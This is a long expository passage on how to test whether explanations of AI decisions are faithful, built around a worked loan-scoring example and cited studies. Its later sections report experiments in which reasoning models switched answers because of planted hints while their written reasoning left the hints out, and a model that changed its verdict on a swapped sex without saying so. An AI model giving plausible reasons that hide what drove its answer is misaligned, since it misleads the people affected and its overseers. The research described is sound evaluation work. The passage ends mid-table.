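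None of these critics disputes that an explanation has to depend on the model. A reviewer can meet most of their objections by randomising the weights in every layer and using inputs that contain several possible reasons for the prediction. An explanation that still doesn't change is worthless as evidence about the network. A change shows only that the weights affect the explanation, which may still misdescribe their effect.

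### Remove the features it names

If the applicant's short time at her address drove the refusal, changing it should change her score a lot. Giving her the established customer's 3 years raises the score from −1 to 3, while giving her that customer's debt raises it only to 1, and that customer's income only to 0. This supports the Shapley values, which rank years at the address first. But if the replacement values come from the young applicant, changing the years has no effect, and changing the debt raises the score to 3. So the test depends on the same reference point as the explanation it checks.

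Reviewers also have to choose between removing the named facts and keeping only those facts while replacing the rest. Suppose the bank's letter may give two reasons, and the established customer supplies the replacement values:

| Reasons in the letter | Score after replacing these two | Score after keeping only these two |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 2 | 3 |
| Income and years | 4 | 1 |
| Debt and years | 3 | 0 |

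Replacing income and years raises the score most, so a removal test ranks that pair first. Keeping debt and years brings the score closest to the original −1, so a test of whether the reasons are sufficient ranks that pair first. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that widely used measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the explanation's claim and which comparisons count.

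Removal also creates inputs unlike the training data. Training a network on ordinary photographs doesn't control how it responds to a photograph with most of its pixels painted over. Replacing facts in a credit file can similarly produce a 20-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. When the score drops on such an input, the cause may be the lost information or the strangeness of the input.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses because damaged pictures are unfamiliar to it. Their network recognised 76.68 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new network on pictures damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network had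 failed largely because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

They used this result to build a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest in every training and test picture, trains a new network, and measures its accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often worse. Two other methods did far better. One averages the squares of many noisy gradient maps, and the other computes their variance.

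A drawback of retraining is that the network being tested is no longer the one that made the prediction. If two features carry the same information, removing one may have no effect, since the new network learns to use the other. ROAR scores methods by their average performance over thousands of images, so even a good score doesn't show that a method was right about one patient's scan.

ROAR's ranking of methods has also become doubtful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heat maps without using the network again. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring a map makes ROAR remove solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered dots. On photographs of birds, the retrained network was 71 per cent accurate after half the pixels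 were removed at random, but only 28 per cent accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, so those methods may owe part of their success to the shape of their maps.

If the model is not retrained, the test result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs in *Back to the Baseline* and got different rankings with different replacements, such as grey, noise or shuffled pixels. The best ranking of features also depends on the replacement in a model that is just a weighted sum. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so ranking by that product works best. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output in proportion to the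 weight alone, so ranking by the plain gradient works best. None of the common replacements tested in the paper both removed the information and kept the pictures similar to those the network was trained on.

The warning about unfamiliar inputs has therefore held up better than the rankings of explanation methods. If the replacement is realistic, a removal test can show that a supposedly decisive feature makes no difference to this network's output for this person. Passing the test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it, especially if the same organisation chose both the explanation and the replacement.

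### Plant a rule and look for it

When researchers have no correct answer to check an explanation against, they can create a model for which they know the answer. They add a marker to the training data that gives away the label, check that the trained network relies on the marker, and see whether the explanation identifies it. The loan formula allows the same kind of check on a small scale, since a reader can compare any explanation of it with the formula itself.

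The most informative experiments also include a sound network, one that does not rely on the planted marker, because a method that always highlights the marker would otherwise look perfect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, put a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag moved more than 85 per cent of other X-rays into that age group, and as sound if each of their planted markers moved fewer than 10 per cent. They then compared the heat maps for tagged X-rays with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Plain gradients scored 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one, so a radiologist who saw the tag highlighted could not have inferred from this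 that the network relied on it.

The same team also blurred the backgrounds of images as a less visible marker, and the heat maps could not reliably reveal that a network used it. In another study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the groups given explanations clearly rejected the faulty model without a hint about what might be wrong, and only one did with a hint. That group's tool tests a concept the user names in advance, so it is of little help if nobody suspects the concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanation methods detect unknown shortcuts and gives a more optimistic view, that some methods may be able to.

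A recent experiment gives more reason to doubt heat maps. One of the best-known successes of explainable AI was the discovery that a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, recreated the situation with cats and dogs. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a watermark. In a second set, half the pictures of each animal had one, so the watermark didn't help to tell them apart. A third set had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark didn't help.

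Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every case, including for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the network had learned to link the watermark with dogs explained at most 3 per cent. The maps again resembled the output of an edge filter. Signed maps might do better, because Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the shares, and the signs were the part that responded to the weights in the 2018 randomisation test. Still, a map of this kind would have highlighted the horse photographer's watermark even if the network had not used it.

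The results are better for words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules based on trigger words in text classifiers. The difficult rules were those that any one of several words could activate. Deleting one trigger then changes nothing because another still activates the rule, so a method that deletes one word at a time misses triggers. On the hardest rule of this kind, only 49 per cent of the words that LIME ranked highest were real triggers. For Kernel SHAP, which removes words in combinations, the figure was about 97 per cent or more on such rules.

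Another recent approach looks for departures from a model's normal pattern of explanations. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applied it to classifiers that combine images with text. The method flagged every shortcut planted in images and 73.8 per cent of those planted in text, with no false alarms. That is promising, but the researchers tested their own method on small samples, and the method requires reference cases without the shortcut.

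If a method finds a planted rule, that is evidence that it can find rules of that kind. It may still miss what a bank's network learned from thousands of files, where no one knows the correct explanation. A reviewer should look for a planted-rule test on the same type of data and reject a method that fails it.

### Repeat the run and change the input slightly

One easy test is to run the explanation program again on the same case. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, may give a different answer each time. If the main reason changes between runs, the bank shouldn't print it on a letter. Taking more samples often makes the numbers stable, but it doesn't help when two facts really are tied, as debt and years are for the loan applicant.

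The reviewer can also alter the input slightly and check whether the explanation changes. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites 2018 work by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola on how almost identical inputs can receive very different explanations even though the prediction hasn't changed. Leonelli considers this unavoidable when a simpler function approximates a complex one, and thinks an explanation that varies arbitrarily is worse than none in institutions that must treat similar cases consistently.

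Explanations of two similar cases can differ sharply and still be true of the model, as the loan formula shows. Two people each have an income of 2 and have lived at their address for 1 year. One has a debt of 1.01 and scores 2.98; the other has a debt of 0.99 and scores 3. Their debts differ by 20 euros and both get their loans, but the gradient for debt is −2 for the first and 0 for the second. Both gradients are correct, because the network begins to penalise debt between these two points. A smoother explanation would conceal this abrupt change in the network's behaviour.

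To tell this kind of instability from a defect in the method, a reviewer can use the explanation to predict what the network will do and then run the network. A measure called infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison, turns this into a number:

infidelity = average over changes I of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here x is the person's data, I is the amount subtracted from each fact, φ is the list of attributions, and f is the network's score. For the applicant, the gradient for debt is −2, which accurately predicts the effect of small repayments but not large ones. If I subtracts 0.5 from her debt, the gradient predicts a difference in score of −1, and the actual difference is −1 − 0 = −1, so the error is zero. If I subtracts her whole debt of 3, the gradient predicts −6, but the actual difference is −1 − 3 = −4, so the squared error is 4.

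The result again depends on which changes the reviewer includes. Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is true of the model, since a program that returned "debt" as the explanation for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

### Compare several methods

Another precaution is to run several methods and see whether they agree. However, Günther and colleagues cite 2024 work by Krishna and colleagues as evidence that explanation algorithms tend to give widely different results. The loan applicant could therefore receive several conflicting lists.

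Her lists differ because they describe different things, and the formula confirms all of them. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, the Shapley values for her score describe how it differs from another person's, and the Shapley values for the refusal describe contributions to a yes-or-no outcome. Disagreement is a sign of error only if the methods measure the same thing for the same comparison. In that case a reviewer can look for a bug, too few samples or an approximation that doesn't hold.

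Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. Clark and colleagues' five methods agreed about the watermark but were wrong about its role in most of the networks. Several popular methods process the same gradients, so they can share a fault, and their agreement doesn't add independent evidence.

Faithfulness tests can rank explanation methods differently, so the choice of method depends on the choice of test. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop did badly when they randomised the model's weights but clearly beat plain gradients when they covered parts of the image. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose starting from the purpose of the explanation. They examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo designed for credit refusal notices. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names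 the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranking is in effect a faithfulness test, which gives higher scores to notices whose factors are associated with large changes in the credit score when the program replaces them. Whether that is the right test depends on the form of the notice, the rules that govern it and its purposes, such as discouraging discrimination and helping people correct errors.

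A reviewer can ask the bank to state in one sentence what its explanation claims, and the bank should be able to do so. It might claim, for instance, that replacing two particular facts about the applicant with those of a typical approved customer would have raised the score more than replacing any other two. Anyone with access to the network can then check the claim.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

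A developer looking for a fault has more reason to run these tests honestly than a bank that has refused a loan and may face a complaint. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail their purpose in situations like the bank's, because the party that has to explain its decision also picks the explanation method and its settings.

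The loan example supports them, since the bank can change the main reason without saying anything false. If the applicant hires an expert who chooses a different comparison, the two sides will have conflicting lists, both correctly calculated, and nothing in the network determines which one matters. The bank can also choose the test. It could defend "income and years" by citing the effect of replacing those two inputs, or "debt and years" by citing the effect of keeping those two. Developers can also build models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

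A regulator or an industry standard could prescribe in advance the method, the reference group, the output to explain, the number of samples and the test that the explanation must pass. The bank could then no longer choose these after a complaint to get the explanation it wanted, and applicants would receive comparable explanations. This would be an improvement, but prescribing a comparison wouldn't make it right for every applicant, and the bank would still choose the model.

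Outside auditors are the other common proposal, and how much they can achieve depends on their access. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robi Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg for the finding that it is hard to audit explanations of single predictions after the event. The loan example suggests one reason. An auditor who can't run the model, and has only the files, scores and explanations that applicants received, can test the claim that each extra thousand of debt costs this applicant two points only against people who closely resemble her. If each file holds three facts, the auditor may find some. If it holds thirty, even sorting each fact into "high" and "low" gives more than a billion combinations. A bank with a million customers has nobody in most of them, so an explanation can be false without contradicting any other file.

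An auditor who can run the model can enter an invented customer similar to the applicant instead of waiting for a real one. She needs the exact version of the network that made the decision, the settings and random seed of the explanation program, and the reference data. She should first enter the applicant's own file. If the score isn't −1, she has the wrong model or the wrong data, and there is no point in testing the explanation until the bank has accounted for the difference.

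## How much one explanation can prove about a model

Suppose the auditor finds nothing wrong, and the bank has computed the gradient exactly and reported it honestly to the applicant. The gradient is +1 for income, −2 for debt and +2 for years at her address. She will probably conclude that paying off 500 euros of debt would raise her score from −1 to 0 and get her the loan. She would be right about this network, but the gradient doesn't prove it, because it describes the network only at her present debt of 3, and her conclusion is about a debt of 2.5.

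The same claim is false for another network that would have given her the same explanation:

altered score = original score − 10 × max(0, 0.1 − |debt − 2.5|)

The extra term needs three more hidden units. It is zero for debts outside the range from 2,400 to 2,600 euros and subtracts a full point from the score at 2,500. The applicant's score and gradient stay the same, but if she pays off 500 euros, the altered network gives her −1 again and the bank refuses her a second time.

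Her other attributions are also the same for both networks. The Shapley values for the comparison with the established customer use only debts of 2 and 3, where the extra term is zero, so they remain −1, −1 and −3. The integrated gradients path passes through the dent, but the score rises on the way out by as much as it fell on the way in, so the shares remain −1, −4/3 and −8/3. The applicant can't rule out such a dent from the letter, even though no bank would want one.

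### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues build a definition on this problem. It starts from what the recipient knows about the model beforehand, for instance that it is a decision tree, or that it is some differentiable function (one with a well-defined slope everywhere). Let F be the set of all models that fit this knowledge. Once the bank reports the score, the recipient can discard every model that would have given a different one. Once it adds an explanation, she can also discard the models for which that explanation would be wrong. With f for the real model and x₀ for the applicant's data, this leaves two sets:

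F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all models in F_predict for which the explanation at x₀ is also correct

Almost any explanation makes F_explain the smaller set, so this alone is too weak a test of whether an explanation is informative. For example, a decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in the same final group, or leaf, the same output, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out trees with a threshold at exactly the applicant's income, which is useless information.

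Günther and colleagues therefore look at the scores of other people. They draw a random sample S and ask which lists of scores the models in each set could produce on it. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

probability that (score lists possible under F_explain) ⊊ (score lists possible under F_predict) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the first collection is strictly contained in the second. An explanation is therefore informative if there is some chance of drawing people whose scores the recipient now knows more about than she knew from the prediction alone. This requirement is weak, because it is enough to restrict the possible scores in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant. If an explanation is uninformative, then for practically any finite list of other people, it rules out no combination of scores that was possible before.

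The result depends on F. Somebody who has read the loan formula learns nothing from the gradient, since she could have calculated it herself. But if she knows only that the model is a weighted sum, the score and the gradient together determine it completely.

### How the proofs work

Most of the results follow one pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Becomes informative with |
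|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A limit on the slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | A limit on depth, or a limit on slope together with the counterfactual's score |

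The proof for gradients generalizes the dent. It starts with any model that gives the applicant the right score, and any finite list of other applicants. Since none of them matches her exactly, some small ball around her contains none of them. Inside the ball, we can replace the model with one that has the reported gradient, and join the two smoothly at the edge. The new model fits the explanation and gives everyone on the list the same score as before. This works for every starting model, so the explanation rules out no pattern of scores among the other applicants.

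Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help, because a ripple can have any permitted slope at a single point, however small its height. But if the slope can change only slowly, it stays similar near the applicant, so the gradient at her position restricts the scores of people close to her.

SHAP's explanation of one applicant's score may not limit the scores a model gives other people, even though SHAP runs the model on many inputs. Günther and colleagues show this for the version that fills in missing facts from the whole population. The share of the score it assigns to each fact depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who match the applicant exactly on at least one fact, such as income. A random sample of continuous data contains no such people. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore give everyone in the sample any score without changing the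 explanation, by keeping the outputs SHAP depends on and adjusting others outside the sample to restore the average. The same holds for a sum of trees that each use only one fact, although SHAP is normally considered successful on models of that form.

A tree with at most K successive questions has at most 2ᴷ leaves. The proof that SHAP is informative for such a tree uses a sample large enough to occupy every leaf, so the tree cannot adjust its average. With 30 questions, the sample would have to be larger than any bank's list of customers, so this kind of result guarantees very little in practice.

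An anchor can't prove the outcome for a particular person, because the rule has exceptions. If it holds for 95 per cent of the people it covers, anyone the recipient asks about could be among the other 5 per cent. A rule without exceptions does prove the outcome for everyone it covers. A counterfactual proves the outcome for only one profile, unless the bank guarantees that it is the accepted profile nearest to the applicant's. In that case, the model must refuse every closer profile. The programs in use search by rules of thumb, so they can't give that guarantee.

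Günther and colleagues show that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, except overlapping anchors, because changing the model in a very small part of the input space can satisfy each one.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations with statistics such as averages and p-values, which are useful only if people know what question they answer. They argue that counterfactuals and anchors meet this condition, while attribution methods give such different results for "importance" that they can't all be measuring the same thing. This distinction is sensible, but a counterfactual may answer its question for only one hypothetical person.

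### What a guarantee adds

Now suppose the bank also guarantees that the score moves by at most 3 points per unit of distance. One unit is 1,000 euros of income, 1,000 euros of debt or one year at the address, and combined changes count by straight-line distance. The guarantee is true of the loan network, whose slopes are never larger than 1, 2 and 2, because √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3. The applicant is one point short of the cutoff, so

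distance to the nearest accepted profile ≥ (0 − (−1)) / 3 = 1/3

The bank therefore refuses everyone less than 1/3 of a unit away from her. This includes someone with an income of 2.1, a debt of 2.9 and 1.1 years at the address. For this network the bound can't be improved, because the straight-line counterfactual (an income of 2.11, a debt of 2.78 and 1.22 years) lies exactly 1/3 away. The guarantee also rules out the altered network, in which the score can fall by 12 points per 1,000 euros of debt.

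None of this used the gradient. The score and the guarantee were enough. To draw conclusions from the gradient, the applicant needs a guarantee that it is stable around her. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance within some radius, then inside that radius

|new score − (old score + gradient · change)| ≤ (β/2) × distance²

Suppose the bank guarantees β = 1 for everyone less than one unit away from her. If she pays off 600 euros, the gradient predicts a score of −1 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.2, with an error of at most 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. Her new score would be at least 0.02, which proves that this network would accept her. Günther and colleagues show that gradients with such a local guarantee are informative even if the slope can change arbitrarily fast elsewhere.

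A limit on the slope also shows how much margin a counterfactual has. The profile with an income of 2, a debt of 1 and 1 year at the address scores 3. Since the slope is at most 3, the bank accepts everyone within 3/3 = 1 unit of that profile. The profile with a debt of 2.5 scores exactly 0, so it has no margin. If a bank tells applicants the smallest sufficient change, those who fall slightly short of it can still be rejected.

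These guarantees are difficult to establish for a large network. A simple method adds up the largest possible effect of each hidden unit. For the loan network, this gives a slope bound of 1 + 2√2, or about 3.83, which shrinks the proven radius from 0.33 to 0.26. In a network with dozens of layers, the overestimate multiplies from layer to layer, and the radius can become too small to contain any real applicant. Developers can instead limit the slope when they train the network. Günther and colleagues cite 2023 work by Mathieu Serrurier and colleagues, who trained networks with a slope of at most 1 and argued that these are also easier to explain.

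### Attributions that do no better than guessing

An applicant usually wants to know something specific, such as whether repaying 500 euros would get her the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, treat such questions as tests between two hypotheses. They judge a rule for inferring the answer from an attribution by how often it gives "yes" when the answer is yes and how often it gives "no" when the answer is no. Answering by coin toss, however biased the coin, gives rates that add up to 1.

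"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. The result applies to any method that is complete and linear, as long as the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline score. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two parts, each feature's share is the sum of its shares for the two parts.

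The altered loan network is the original network plus a term that depends only on debt, so its shares are the original shares plus the shares of that term. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that a complete method that gives nothing to irrelevant facts must assign all of such a term to debt, and that the amount is the term's value for the applicant minus its value for the reference person. Both values are 0 here, so the two networks get identical shares, although repaying 500 euros works in one and not in the other. If a rule for deciding whether the repayment works answers "yes" with probability p given these shares, it is right with probability p about the original network and 1 − p about the altered one, so the two rates add up to 1.

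A similar term placed at her debt of 3 could make small repayments lower her score without changing any of the shares. The gradient would show this because it depends on the slope at that point. In experiments with trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, while more local methods sometimes did better on tabular data. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness is too restrictive. They keep linearity and build attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it.

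As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A single run shows whether repaying 500 euros would be enough, but broader questions require a sample. If an auditor draws 59 random profiles from a chosen neighbourhood of the applicant and the network refuses all 59, she can be 95 per cent confident that it refuses at least 95 per cent of that neighbourhood, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This is weaker than a proof, but it doesn't assume anything about how smooth the network is. The test requires access to the network, which the applicant rarely has.

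### Useful advice can't always be stable

Reviewers often want similar people to receive similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this can conflict with giving people advice that works. They call an attribution φ recourse sensitive if, whenever a person x can reach a good enough result y by a change of at most some distance δ, φ points towards such a result:

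φ(x) = α × (y − x) for some α > 0 and some such y

If there are several such results, φ may point towards any of them. φ is robust if it is continuous, so a small change in the person never changes the advice abruptly. For any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

An example with only one input, the applicant's debt, shows why. Suppose a lender's network accepts debts of up to 2 and debts of 4 or more, and refuses everyone in between. It might accept the larger debts because people who have them had already passed another lender's checks. Suppose also that nobody can change their debt by more than 1.5. Someone with a debt of 2.4 can then only succeed by repaying, so φ must be negative, while at 3.6 they can only succeed by borrowing more, so φ must be positive. If φ changes continuously between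 these points, it is zero for somebody in the middle, who could succeed by either repaying or borrowing but receives no advice.

Fokkema and colleagues also demonstrate the problem with a program that checks portrait photos. It accepts a photo if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. In one rejected photo, the two were equally bright. Darkening the background would have fixed the photo, but the gradient was zero everywhere, and LIME and SHAP didn't help either.

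Fokkema and colleagues would give up stability rather than useful advice. They suggest telling people about all the directions that work, or at least several, so that the advice doesn't have to jump from one to another. The conflict between the two goals also disappears for some simple models. In the loan network, any mixture of two accepted profiles is also accepted. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest accepted profile, by straight-line distance, is then always unique and changes smoothly as the applicant's profile changes. Adding a single squared term to a weighted sum can remove this property.

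Retraining creates a related conflict. If two facts carry nearly the same information, such as gross and net income, the network may rely more on the first after one training run and more on the second after the next. A faithful ranking of the facts by importance must then change between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once in this situation. Averaging over many trained models is one way to avoid the conflict, but the average no longer describes the particular network that refused the applicant.

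### What follows for networks in use

All these proofs construct a model that fits the explanation but behaves unexpectedly elsewhere. They don't show that training tends to produce such models. If many past borrowers owed about 2,500 euros and repaid, training would work against a dent at that point. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only what a recipient can exclude with certainty, and leave arguments from probability to future work. So the applicant's guess about repaying 500 euros may well be a good one.

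Such guesses have to be tested empirically, and the evidence so far isn't reassuring. Bilodeau and colleagues got their near-chance results on trained networks. Günther and colleagues note that the gradients of ordinary image networks are often too noisy to interpret. Training also constrains a network least where it has few examples. Smooth behaviour is therefore hardest to assume for an applicant with an unusual combination of facts, who also has the most reason to question her score.

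Explanations are still useful for debugging despite these limits. The developers who learned from LIME that their classifier relied on the word "Posting" didn't have to treat the explanation as proof, because they could count how often the word occurred in each class of the training data. An explanation that is right only some of the time is a useful hint to someone who can check it, but a loan applicant usually can't.

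A bank that sends her an attribution from a deep network, with no guarantee about how the network behaves on inputs close to hers, has therefore not proved what would happen if she changed her debt, or that it treats similar people alike. The attribution may still be true and the refusal may still be right. But even with a guarantee, the refusal could be wrong, because the bound of 1/3 proves only that the bank refuses her near neighbours as well, and all of them might have repaid.

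The theorems also cover different models. Günther and colleagues' results on SHAP and anchors are about decision trees. For deep networks, the relevant results are theirs on gradients and counterfactuals and those of Bilodeau and colleagues on complete and linear methods. A network of fixed size can't compute every differentiable function, but this helps the recipient only if someone can tell her which functions it can't compute.

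Günther and colleagues restrict their claims to tabular data. Their main theorems assume that any combination of input values can occur, at least within some range. Images don't fit this assumption, because almost all combinations of pixel values look like static and never occur as photographs. They also leave text and language models to future work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar but more informal conclusion about language models, that attributions computed after training can succeed in principle but standard training does not guarantee that they will.

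## Explanations from language models and from tracing their computation

The loan network returns only a score, so a separate program has to explain it, whereas a language model can write an explanation itself. Public offices, insurers and employers now use language models to read files, claims and applications. A model that recommends refusing a benefit can add that the applicant's proof of income is incomplete. The applicant can check this reason by opening the file, which she cannot do with a Shapley value.

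But she can't tell from the letter whether the missing proof affected the refusal. A language model is a network that processes text in small pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a score, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model writes both the recommendation and the reasons this way. Training favours text that reads like a competent writer's work, but nothing requires the words after "because" to name whatever raised the score of "refuse". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) therefore distinguishes convincing explanations from faithful ones.

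Reasons written after the recommendation can't have influenced it. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in a chain of thought, which can affect the answer because the network processes it before answering. But the answer can also depend directly on the file, and a fact in the file can shape the reasoning without appearing in it.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023. They added a feature to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the model's reasoning mentioned the feature. In some prompts, the answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. Richard Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that such features systematically swayed the models' answers to hard reasoning tasks, although the reasoning never mentioned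 them.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

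Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. The hints given as text switched the answer to that option 10,276 times. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and the rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the 12 models. The rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

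These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost double Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. If an office quotes a single faithfulness rate for its model, the figure therefore means little without a description of the test.

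Using a rough count of keywords, Young also found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. An office that sends somebody a letter with only the final answer may therefore be withholding the only text in which the decisive factor appears.

Omissions also occur without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions, both in models that produce long chains of thought and in models that don't, though the reasoning of those that do was generally more faithful.

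### Does an omission make the reasons false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. A network performs a huge number of operations at once, so any short text about them has to leave things out. They reproduced the earlier finding with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases, and then examined the omissions more closely.

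In one experiment they replaced the reasoning with three dots, a test that Tamera Lanham and colleagues had proposed in 2023. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. They also drew many responses to the same question. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts hardly helped these models mention hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the options.

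Their most informative experiment combines a question without the hint with reasoning that the model wrote when it had the hint:

indirect effect = p(hinted answer, given the plain question and the reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer, given the plain question and the reasoning written without it)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the hinted answer. For the professor's suggestion, the effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't name the professor. The hint had therefore influenced the answer through the reasoning text, which was more than a justification made up afterwards.

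This is a fair defence of written reasoning for researchers, but it does little for a claimant. If her nationality leads a model to give weight to gaps in her papers that it would ignore in another file, the reasons in her letter did contribute to the refusal, but they leave out the fact she would need to challenge it, which is that her nationality affected the decision. The model's written reasoning may also be a poor place to look for that fact. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's internal numbers, taken before it had written a word, to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of a monitoring model that read the entire reasoning.

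### When stated reasons are useful

An explanation can also prove its worth by helping somebody predict what the model will do with a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements on short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for their reasons. A panel of five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the judgement on another profile from the same data that differed in at most two facts, once without the reasons and once with them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons delivered:

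gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the reasons and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own reasons were also more useful than reasons that another model wrote for the same answer.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, however, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle that one should not actively intervene. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. When the task was to predict a person's income, misleading explanations were more common if the person's education or occupation was changed, but not if sex, race or age was, so they don't seem to be mainly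 about hiding prejudice.

Stated reasons are therefore informative on average for a yes-or-no question about a short profile with a few clear facts. But a benefits file may run to dozens of pages, and the applicant has only one explanation, which may be misleading. It is also uncertain whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

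### One file, two nationalities

Suppose a benefits office runs every file through a language model, which recommends "grant" or "refuse" and gives reasons. It recommends refusing a Romanian applicant, and the stated reason is that her proof of income is incomplete. Nationality is irrelevant to this benefit. An auditor changes only her nationality, to that of the country where she lives, and resubmits the file.

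| Result for the changed file | Neither set of reasons mentions nationality | The reasons cite nationality |
|---|---|---|
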